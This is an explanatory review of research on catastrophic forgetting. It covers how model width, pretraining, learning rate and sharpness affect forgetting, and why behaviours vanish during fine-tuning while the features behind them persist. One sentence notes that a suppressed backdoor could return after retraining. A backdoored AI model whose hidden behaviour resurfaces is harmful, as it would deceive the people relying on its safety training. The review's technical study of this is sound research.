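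They also simulated an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Their equation for forgetting has the same form as in the lazy regime, except that the tangent kernel changes as the features move. The simulation takes a lot of computation, so they ran it on only two tasks and 30 images of digits. It closely matched real networks of finite width, and the best $\gamma_0$ was again about 0.1. Above the threshold, wider networks in this setting forgot more than narrow ones.

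The same account explains the conflict over training length. When Graldi and colleagues trained ordinary networks for longer on each task, the features moved further, forgetting increased, and the advantage of width shrank. It may also explain why depth doesn't help, since adding layers makes the kernel change more during training under both scaling methods. With a version of μP that corrects for depth, forgetting barely changed when the researchers added layers. They describe the depth results as preliminary.

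Graldi and colleagues conclude that width reduces forgetting only when it reduces feature learning. This fits the comparison between the two scaling methods well, but it is complicated by the learning rate, which rises with the square of $\gamma_0$ and so is a hundred times higher at $\gamma_0 = 1$ than at $\gamma_0 = 0.1$. They suggest it may become too high for the rich regime, which could account for some of the sudden rise in forgetting.

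Second, wider networks below the threshold forgot less even at the same $\gamma_0$, which is supposed to keep feature movement constant. In their measurements, the effect of width on feature movement showed no matching change at the threshold. Reduced interference could explain this. In a narrow network, the tangent kernel between two inputs differs randomly from its infinite-width value, and Wenger and colleagues give this difference as roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Widening the network reduces this chance overlap. But the infinite-width value depends on the inputs and is generally not zero, so extra width cannot make the gradients of two truly overlapping tasks perpendicular. If this is right, the remaining benefit of width in the lazy regime should level off.

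### The similarity of the tasks

How far features move also depends on the data. Graldi and colleagues varied the similarity between tasks on the shuffled-pixel digit benchmark by leaving some of the pixels in place. When tasks were more similar, the features moved less at the same $\gamma_0$, and the sharp rise in forgetting began at a higher $\gamma_0$, so the best $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1. The value of 0.1 is therefore specific to the tasks, and a network could safely learn richer features from a sequence of tasks that changes little.

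A second experiment used TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. With five tasks of two classes each, the results resembled those on Split-CIFAR10, and wider networks did not forget less. With five tasks of 40 classes each, forgetting rose with $\gamma_0$ at first but then fell, and the best value of $\gamma_0$ was 1. The features moved a lot during the first task but hardly changed in later ones. The first task was broad enough to produce features that the later tasks could reuse, which Graldi and colleagues call the "pretraining effect". With 40 classes per task, wider networks forgot less even when $\gamma_0$ was high.

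In practice, then, the claim that "width helps only where it reduces feature learning" is about feature learning during later training. A network can learn rich features in its first stage and then be effectively lazy, because the next tasks need little that it does not already represent. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the later tasks would have a small residual signal.

### Pretrained image models

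The evidence that larger networks forget less is clearest for networks pretrained on a broad dataset. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million photographs in roughly 26,000 categories. They then fine-tuned each model on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while a model of the same type with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

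To compare models fairly, they recorded accuracy on both tasks at many points during the second round of training, using several learning rates. For each model, this gives a curve, which they call the forgetting frontier, showing the best accuracy on the new task at each level of accuracy on the old one. Larger pretrained models had better frontiers. The pattern held in two families of image model and on tasks less like the pretraining data, such as house numbers and clip art, though it was less clear for some of the smaller models.

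The rate of improvement varied widely between datasets. The average error on the two tasks fell as a power of model size, with exponents from −0.31 to −1.53 on datasets other than CIFAR. At those rates, doubling the number of parameters would cut the error by between about 19% and 65%. The exponents do not measure forgetting alone, because the error also includes failures to learn the second task.

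Larger models also start out more accurate, and Ramasesh and colleagues checked whether this explained their result. They stopped the first round of fine-tuning early, so that the pretrained models were only as accurate as models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less, and the larger ones still did better than the smaller ones. Among models trained from scratch, size made no clear difference, which agrees with the 2020 results on width. However, these models trained for 15,000 steps on each task, compared with about 500 for the pretrained models. Under Graldi and colleagues' account, such long training could itself have removed the benefit of size.

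Training length did not have the same effect on pretrained models. Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned them on the first task for up to ten times as many steps as needed, and the forgetting frontier did not get worse. Extra steps may do little harm when the features are already good enough for the task.

To look for a mechanism, they also measured how much the last-layer features for different classes overlapped, where zero means the features are at right angles. The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a model trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained model of the same design. Overlap fell with size in pretrained models, but did not clearly fall in models trained from scratch. This supports the interference explanation, because when only the output layer changes, the tangent kernel between two examples is the inner product of their features. However, the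 evidence is a correlation, and each task in their main experiments had its own output layer, so the forgetting had to come from changes in the layers below, which that argument does not cover.

### Conflicting results in language models

Ramasesh and colleagues saw similar trends in preliminary tests on language models, but not the steep improvement they had found in image models. Later results conflict. Yun Luo and colleagues (2023) found that larger language models forgot more during continual fine-tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises the effect as a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

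*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same trend, more consistently and across a wider range of model sizes. Its experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The paper suggests that larger models generally forget less when the new dataset is large, as in continued pretraining.

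*CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. It grouped models from several families into small, medium and large, and measured many abilities after different kinds of post-training. Smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations, but for most other abilities neither small nor large models were reliably more stable. The training objective, the data and the ability being tested mattered more than size. Pooling families may hide trends within a family, because models of similar size can differ in design and pretraining.

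These studies differ in at least four ways that could produce an apparent effect of size or hide a real one: how well the models performed at the start, the learning rate, the amount of training relative to model size, and the point at which the experimenters compared the models.

### Starting performance

A model cannot lose an ability it never had. Suppose a small model and a large model take a test with four choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and both are then fine-tuned on something else.

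| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 28% | 50% |
| Score after | 25% | 40% |
| Average forgetting | 3 points | 10 points |
| Relative forgetting | 11% | 20% |
| Share of the above-chance score lost | 100% | 40% |

The large model forgot more by the two usual measures, even though the small model lost everything it knew. Relative forgetting does not correct for this, because most of the small model's starting score came from guessing. Results such as Yun Luo and colleagues' are therefore hard to interpret without the starting scores and the score expected from guessing.

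Deliberate unlearning is an example of the same difficulty. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), models of several sizes first learned a set of documents and were then trained to forget them. Before the removal training, larger models reproduced more of the text word for word. The reproduction score rose as the 0.269 power of model size, so a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 1.9 times as high, until the score approached its maximum. After removal, the scores were in a similar range at every size. The larger models therefore lost more, but only because they had memorised more. They also kept more of their other abilities, which scores on the removed documents do not measure.

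Matching models at the start avoids this problem but can mean that they differ in how much training they have had. Marek and colleagues' larger models, for example, reached the same pretraining loss with less training. Ramasesh and colleagues instead gave all their models the same number of pretraining passes and matched accuracy by shortening the first round of fine-tuning. Both designs leave the models different in more than size, which is probably unavoidable.

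### Learning rate and training data

Developers usually train larger language models with smaller learning rates. In an experiment that does the same, a larger model may forget less simply because its updates are smaller. Using one learning rate for every size doesn't solve the problem, since the same rate can move features more or less depending on the width and the scaling method. Under ordinary scaling, a fixed rate moves features less in wider networks, while under μP the rate would have to rise with width to keep feature movement constant. A fair comparison requires testing several learning rates at each size and comparing the best trade-off each model can achieve between new learning and forgetting.

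The amount of new data matters as well. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) restates an earlier scaling law for how much fine-tuning raises a model's loss on its pretraining data:

$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data, $N$ is now the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each kind of data. With $D$ fixed, larger models forget less, but they are also trained on fewer new tokens per parameter, like the larger Pythia models described earlier. If developers increase the data in proportion to the model, the first term is proportional to $N^{\beta-\alpha}$, so larger models forget less only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

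This law describes loss, while Yun Luo and colleagues' result is about test scores, so both could be correct. A modest rise in loss can make many correct answers wrong if the model only slightly preferred them, and a large model may have more such answers to lose.

Studies differ on whether more pretraining data per parameter increases forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small language models forget more, but in Ramasesh and colleagues' image models it improved the forgetting frontier at every checkpoint from 50,000 to 250,000 steps. More varied pretraining data helped too, although a model pretrained on one-sixteenth of the photographs lost only 3% on the first CIFAR-10 task. The image models saw the same photographs many times, so later steps may have improved their features without adding much new information to store. Marek and colleagues' most heavily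 trained model, by contrast, was probably close to its capacity. Longer pretraining could therefore reduce forgetting until a model nears its capacity and increase it after that, but no experiment here follows one kind of model through both stages.

Models released in several sizes often train on similar amounts of text, so the larger ones train on less text per parameter. This could also explain why they forget less.

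### Comparing models at equal performance on the new task

The last choice is when to stop training. After the same number of steps, a larger model may have learned more of the new task and changed more as a result. It would then appear to forget more, even if it lost less on the old task for each point it gained on the new one. Conversely, a very lazy network may appear to retain its old abilities well because it has hardly learned anything new.

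Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, avoided this problem by comparing models across the whole range of new-task performance. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen 2.5 language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer chemistry questions, and repeated the training with many combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes and other settings. For each model size, they plotted accuracy on the new questions against scores on older tests of common sense, general knowledge, coding and other abilities, then fitted a curve to the best runs.

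The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes. Every model could become highly accurate on the chemistry questions only by losing a substantial part of its performance on the older tests. This counts against both explanations of why size should help. If updates interfered less in the larger models, or if those models had more room for new material, they should have lost less for the same gain in chemistry.

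The result covers one new task and one family of models, and the largest model is less than five times the size of the smallest. The learning rates may also have favoured the smaller models. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Shenfeld and colleagues list a search from 0.00001 to 0.00009. If they used the same range for the 14-billion-parameter model, which may work better with lower rates, they could have missed its best trade-off.

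Ramasesh and colleagues also compared whole trade-off curves, and their larger models did better. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the different results. In the image experiments, the old task was a simple classification that the model had just learned, and the new task used photographs of the same kind. The pretrained features probably suited both tasks, so learning the second required little change to them. The Qwen models had far more varied old abilities, and their chemistry training used answers written by another language model, which could require them to change their style as well as their knowledge.

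Most of the image models also had a separate output layer for each task, so learning new classes could not directly replace the old answers. A language model uses the same output layer for everything, and fine-tuning it on one kind of answer can change how it responds to unrelated questions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that test scores can fall because of a format mismatch, without a real loss of ability. Their comparison of the three sizes relies on such scores, so a larger model could have kept more of its features than a smaller one and still shown the same trade-off.

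## Why can a behaviour disappear while the feature behind it remains?

When a behaviour disappears during fine-tuning, the training may have erased the underlying ability or only suppressed it. A suppressed ability may return after a little retraining, which is helpful if developers want it back but a problem if it was a backdoor.

### Early evidence of recoverable abilities

Researchers found seemingly lost abilities in fine-tuned models well before anyone worked out how long those abilities last. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore abilities that a language model appeared to have lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that a drop in performance often reflects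 a decline in "task alignment", roughly the model's readiness to apply its knowledge to a given task, and that the first steps of training on a new task can cause this decline.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small models for abilities that fine-tuning appeared to have removed. They trained a model to count letters in a string, almost always the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model no longer reported the count of *a*, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old answers. They call a small addition on top of an intact ability a "wrapper". When they used a learning rate ten times higher,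 they found with probes that the old count itself had degraded.

Researchers trained models to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. One fine-tuning method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on twists. After both models were trained on twists for 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's.

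These experiments show that an ability can outlast the behaviour, but not what eventually destroys it or when.

### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues studied this in an artificial language, where they knew exactly which features a model needed. A sequence starts from a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol has six alternative rules. The pairs these rules produce are like synonyms for the same hidden symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so the hidden symbols can always be worked out from the tokens.

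Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training for up to 10 million steps on sequences that used only the other three. The new data contained no old examples, and the loss had no explicit penalty for using a deleted rule.

To measure the behaviour, they let the model write sequences, reconstructed the hidden symbols, and counted how many had been expanded with a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, about half of the symbols were expanded this way.

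To measure the features, Luo and colleagues took a sequence written with kept rules and rewrote one hidden symbol with a deleted synonym. If the model still represents the two versions as equivalent, the similarity between its activations at a later token should be close to 1. As a baseline, they replaced the symbol with a different one. They also trained a linear probe to identify hidden symbols in sequences that used kept rules, then tested it on deleted rules. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both in the same way.

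The share of deleted rules in the output fell quickly to almost zero, but the similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the model could still use deleted rules that appeared earlier in a sequence to predict the next token almost as well as the grammar allows. This ability declined only when the similarity did.

### Fast suppression

The output changes quickly because the gradient from every batch lowers the probability of the deleted rules and raises that of the kept rules. At the start of fine-tuning, the model gives the deleted rules about half of the probability, but the new data contain no examples of them.

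Luo and colleagues calculated the strength of this push for a model that keeps its features fixed and trains only a linear output layer. The first update is proportional to the difference between the old and new probabilities of the next token. For a rule at level $\ell$, counting up from the visible tokens, this difference shrinks roughly as $1/k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of rules kept per symbol. If a weaker push takes proportionally longer to work, the suppression time is

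$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto k^{\ell/2}$$

When three rules are kept, suppression should take about 5.2 times as long at the fourth level as at the first. The measured curves fitted this pattern, and the lowest level changed first.

However, the calculation justifies the formula only for the lowest level. When Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the whole model, it matched the real model's timing at that level but was too slow at the others. Some change in the features therefore seems to speed up suppression at the higher levels, even though the model still represents deleted and kept rules as synonyms. It is still unknown why the formula works at those levels.

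### Slow drift

Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss of the features to drift. Each batch is a random sample, so its gradient differs slightly from the average. These differences keep moving the parameters even when the average gradient doesn't affect the features. Unlike a dormant unit, a feature can drift if its parameters also help process the new data.

Because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients by their recent size, every step has a size of about $\eta$, the learning rate, even when the gradient is small. This makes it possible to predict how much slower drift should be. If $t$ successive steps all go in the same direction, the parameter moves

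$$\eta t$$

If each step is equally likely to go up or down, most of the movement cancels. The squares of independent steps add up on average, so the squared displacement is about $t\eta^2$, and the typical displacement is

$$\eta\sqrt{t}$$

To move a parameter a distance $d$, a persistent gradient therefore needs $d/\eta$ steps, whereas random steps need $d^2/\eta^2$. Suppression time should be proportional to $1/\eta$ and drift time to $1/\eta^2$. For $d = 0.01$, a tenfold cut in the learning rate has these effects:

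| | Steps at $\eta$ = 0.0001 | Steps at $\eta$ = 0.00001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent gradient (suppression) | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Random steps (drift) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times |

In practice, suppression and drift may require different displacements, but the increases in the last column don't depend on $d$. A lower learning rate therefore widens the gap between losing a behaviour and losing its features. If developers cut the rate tenfold and train for ten times as many steps, they get the same suppression with about a third of the drift.

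### Tests of the noise explanation

Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate, and the feature curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate squared. Over this tenfold range the two rules differ by a factor of ten, so the data clearly distinguish them. Late in training, the model's distance from its pretrained parameters also grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$, as expected from accumulated noise.

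Luo and colleagues tested whether the features decay because the loss keeps pushing the deleted rules' probability down after they have almost vanished from the output. They dropped a wrong token from the loss once its raw score was more than 8 below the highest score, a gap at which it is about 3,000 times less likely than the leading token. The deleted rules' share of the output then levelled off at a small value, but the features decayed exactly as before, which rules out continued suppression as the cause. Some average gradient could remain, because the model might still be improving on the kept rules, but a steady gradient of that kind should give a $1/\eta$ rule.

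They then added a pull toward the pretrained weights. At every step, it moved each weight a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way back to its pretrained value, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the simple random-walk model, such a pull stops the displacement from growing beyond about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 0.01, which a free parameter would reach after 10,000 steps. In the experiments, a weak pull made the features disappear later, and a strong pull preserved them for the whole run. The pull hardly affected suppression, which needs only a small displacement that the fine-tuning gradient can maintain.

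Weight decay applies the same pull, but toward zero, so it moves the weights away from their pretrained values over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. It also left suppression unchanged, but the features disappeared earlier whenever this decay time was shorter than the time drift would have taken to destroy them. The decay time grows as $1/\eta$ and the drift time as $1/\eta^2$, so weight decay is more likely to destroy a feature before drift does when the learning rate is low.

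### Recovery of the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. When they started after suppression but before the features had decayed, the model relearned the deleted rules at the three upper levels much faster than an untrained model learned them. When they started after the features had decayed, the model kept this advantage only at the top level and relearned the others more slowly than an untrained model learned them. They ran this test with only one random seed.

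Relearning became slower while the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%. Further fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely to appear in the output, and retraining had to reverse this first. Slow relearning therefore does not by itself show that a feature has gone.

Prompting restored the deleted rules much less than retraining did. When the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the fine-tuned model still wrote almost all of the second half with kept rules. This differs from the recovery that Kotha and colleagues found in language models, perhaps because nothing in the artificial grammar links deleted rules in one half to deleted rules in the other.

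### Checks in natural language

In the bilingual model, French disappeared from the output well before 100 steps of English-only training (about 3.3 million tokens), and the model's internal representations of French began to decay after about 100 steps. Luo and colleagues found the same order when they trained on French alone, and in a second model that used English and Turkish, which have very different grammars.

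After 100 steps of training on English, the model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained on both languages. After 1,000 steps, recovery took almost as long as it took a model pretrained only on English to learn French. A French passage had also stopped helping the model predict the English sentence that followed it. So the French features did not last long.

It is also less clear that noise destroyed the French features. Luo and colleagues ran the English-only training with a single seed and used only one learning rate, so they could not test the $1/\eta^2$ rule. The average gradient may not have been negligible, because such a small model still had English to learn, and those updates could have overwritten French. Weight decay probably wasn't the cause, since it would have needed about 167,000 steps at their settings, and a version without it gave similar results.

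Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for programming, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They rewrote about 835,000 Python files to follow a single convention, either for indentation or for inserting values into text, without changing what the programs did. They then measured whether the models lost the alternatives. Luo and colleagues report the separation between behaviour and features only "in limited cases", so the evidence that it extends to larger, widely used models is weak.

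### Suppression by a shared shift

Deleting rules is a gentle form of fine-tuning because it teaches the model nothing new. Palit and colleagues examined what happens when new facts replace old ones in the training data. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people. For each attribute, such as hometown, they drew each group's answers from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

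The model's recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the training data still contained no facts about the first group, before slowly declining.

Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to what the facts have in common. The model answers every question about a hometown in a similar way, so the activations for different people share a component. An update that makes the second half of the answers more likely for new people does the same for everyone. In a simplified model, the activations for every old fact move at the rate

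$$-\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overlap between the representations of different people and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. Because all the old facts move together, the differences between them survive. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's raw scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in language models that keeps the overall size of the activations fixed. Because of this limit, a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies each person. This helps at first, when the model's guesses about the new people are wrong, but hinders the model once it has learned their individual answers. The gradient then reverses the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

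Palit and colleagues saw the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B when they fine-tuned it on invented people. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered. They suggest that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products differed in other ways too.

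The slow decline has a different cause from the drift in the artificial grammar. Palit and colleagues found that the representation of each old fact gradually moved toward the answers of the new facts it most resembled. This is gradient interference, because the average gradient acts on the old fact. Luo and colleagues' noise explanation may therefore apply only when the new data omit old material but don't conflict with it.

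### Features and circuits over time

Two other studies looked inside networks as they continued training on new material. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* tracks features in an image classifier with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a shared list of features for several saved versions of a network. As the classifier learned five pairs of image classes one after another, the main features for earlier classes stayed active, but their vectors became shorter, so they contributed less to the activations. Rebuilding the output layer to match the features' new directions restored the lost accuracy only for the first pair of classes, so for the other pairs the loss was not merely due to the output layer using the wrong directions. In this case the features had faded along with the behaviour, probably because the new tasks still activated them but used them differently.

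In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught four language models about concepts with made-up names, then trained them on invented biographies. For each concept, they looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's connections that could reproduce at least 70% of the model's performance. During the biography training, the circuits briefly became denser, then thinned out and stabilised.

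Concepts with denser circuits, which Yao and colleagues interpret as more redundant, lost more in the second stage (a correlation of 0.46 in GPT-2 Large). But the models had also learned these concepts more strongly and so had more to lose, which weakens this apparent evidence against redundancy as protection. The method selects connections by their effect on the output, so a circuit may lose connections because the model has stopped using a feature that it still represents.

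### Would a larger model drift more slowly?

In the artificial grammar, features outlasted behaviour because no average gradient acted on them, and this happened in a model with only 12.6 million parameters. A feature therefore doesn't need a large network to survive the loss of its behaviour, though network size could still affect how long the feature lasts.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends on how developers set the learning rate. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each of size about 1, and noise has moved each of its weights by $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If these movements are independent, the unit's total changes by about

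$$\eta\sqrt{nt}$$

At a fixed learning rate, a wider layer would then drift faster. But if developers make the learning rate inversely proportional to $n$, the change is proportional to $\sqrt{t/n}$, so features last for a time proportional to the width. Suppression would take the same time at every width, because $n$ weights moving persistently in the same direction change the total by $\eta n t$. Width doesn't help features last if the noise moves all the weights together, because the noise then changes the total by $\eta n\sqrt{t}$. Real noise is probably partly correlated across weights.

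Mathematical studies of drift don't give a general answer either. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a linear network that keeps training after it has learned to reproduce its input. For random inputs with $n$ dimensions, the rate of drift in the hidden layer is

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

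where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay. The width of the hidden layer does not appear in the formula. Doubling $n$ from 10 to 20 makes drift almost four times as fast, but adding hidden units has no effect. The learning rate appears cubed because this network uses plain gradient descent, and noise has to push it slightly away from its best solution before it can drift. A tenfold cut in the learning rate would therefore slow drift by a factor of 1,000. They also found that inputs the network saw more often drifted more slowly.

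In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025), the effect of a representation's size on its drift depends on where the noise comes from. One of the paper's models compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs. When the noise comes from parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore, drift is proportional to $(m-1)(n-m)$. With 20 inputs, this product is 60 for 5 outputs, 90 for 10 and 18 for 19, so drift rises and then falls as the representation grows. When random noise acts directly on the weights, drift increases steadily with $m$.

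In all of these models, the data stay the same and the network's outputs remain correct while its representations rotate. The formulas describe how fast features move, not how fast they are lost. Luo and colleagues instead measured when deleted rules stopped sharing a representation with kept rules.

Luo and colleagues did not measure drift in grammar models of different sizes, and their results for the two Qwen models are too limited to show how size affects it. Features lasted longer in the versions of the grammar with 8 or 10 rules per symbol than in the version with 6, but the models for the 8- and 10-rule versions had trained ten times as long beforehand and had larger weights, which the same amount of noise may disturb less. A difference in learning rate could also be mistaken for an effect of size. If developers fine-tune a larger model at a third of the smaller model's rate, the $1/\eta^2$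 rule alone would make its features last nine times as many steps.

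## Which training choices preserve or erase old features?

Developers can rarely change a model's size once they have pretrained it, but they can choose how later training updates it. If the model has learned the old data well, the curvature term from earlier gives the rise in the old loss as roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is how far the parameters move in total and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss along that path. Developers can therefore reduce the damage by making the parameters move less or by sending them in a less harmful direction. They can also add a penalty that holds the old outputs in place.

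### Fine-tuning learning rates

Marek and colleagues pretrained language models with 6 million parameters to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates to the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates led to less forgetting but needed more steps. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps with no further benefit.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied why the learning rate matters even when models reach the same loss. They fine-tuned four language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, on a dataset of assistant dialogues. At any given training loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and the main directions in their activations had rotated further from those of the original model.

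The reason can be seen in a single step. Suppose the new loss has slope $g$ and curvature $h$ along the step. A step of length $\alpha$ lowers the loss by $g\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}h\alpha^2$, while the features rotate by an amount roughly proportional to $\alpha$. The rotation for each unit of progress is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{g - \tfrac{1}{2}h\alpha}$$

With $g = 1$ and $h = 10$, this ratio is 1.05 for a step of 0.01 and 2 for a step of 0.1. The slope flattens along the larger step, so the last part of the step barely lowers the loss but rotates the features as much as the first part. For very small steps the ratio approaches $1/g$, which fits the diminishing returns that Marek and colleagues found. Greater curvature has the same effect as a longer step, so a sharper model should lose more of its features at the same learning rate.

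Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a limit on the damage from one step. To first order, the old loss can rise by no more than a constant times

$$\eta\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the current loss on the new data. The square root appears because a low loss means the model's predictions are close to their targets, which limits the length of the gradient. The new loss here has a role like that of the residual signal in Huang and colleagues' account. The limit assumes the worst possible angle between gradients, so the real damage may be much smaller.

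Their method, FINCH, makes the learning rate inversely proportional to $\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}}$, so training takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones later. They tested it by teaching two models facts about invented authors:

| Method | New facts, Qwen3-4B | Old tests, Qwen3-4B | New facts, Llama-3-8B | Old tests, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
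| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The "old tests" columns give the average change in points on four general benchmarks. A small learning rate protected the old abilities here too, but the models learned far fewer of the new facts. Marek and colleagues' slow runs didn't have this shortfall, probably because each run continued until it reached the target loss.

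### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining improves a model but can also make it easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B on assistant dialogues. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on general tests. Its overall performance then matched that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but by then it had been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

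Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more harm the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But it also gives the network larger weights, which amplify noise, and this adds

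$$2d\gamma^2\sigma$$

to the loss after a disturbance, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, a feature of strength 0.5 saves 0.25 and costs 0.04. A feature of strength 0.05 saves only 0.0025 and costs 0.004, so the disturbed network would have been better off without it. This network has room for every feature, so a model can become fragile without running out of capacity.

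Rofin and colleagues blame the learning rate during pretraining, which developers usually reduce towards the end. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the parameters overshoot the minimum and land further away each time. A high learning rate therefore prevents a network from settling in very sharp minima, and lowering the rate makes this possible.

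Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, but results from SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B fit this argument. Both were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness from how much noise in the weights changed each model's predictions. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and developers often change the data late in pretraining too.

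The falling learning rate also cannot be the only reason longer-trained models are more fragile. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, which may have given sharpness more time to grow.

### Sharpness or lack of capacity?

Marek and colleagues instead attribute overtraining to a lack of spare capacity, which they inferred from a model's size and pretraining loss. A good test would therefore hold size and loss constant and vary only sharpness.

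In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher, which favours parameters around which the loss changes little. After pretraining on 192 billion tokens, they fine-tuned the 60-million-parameter models on code. At the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model.

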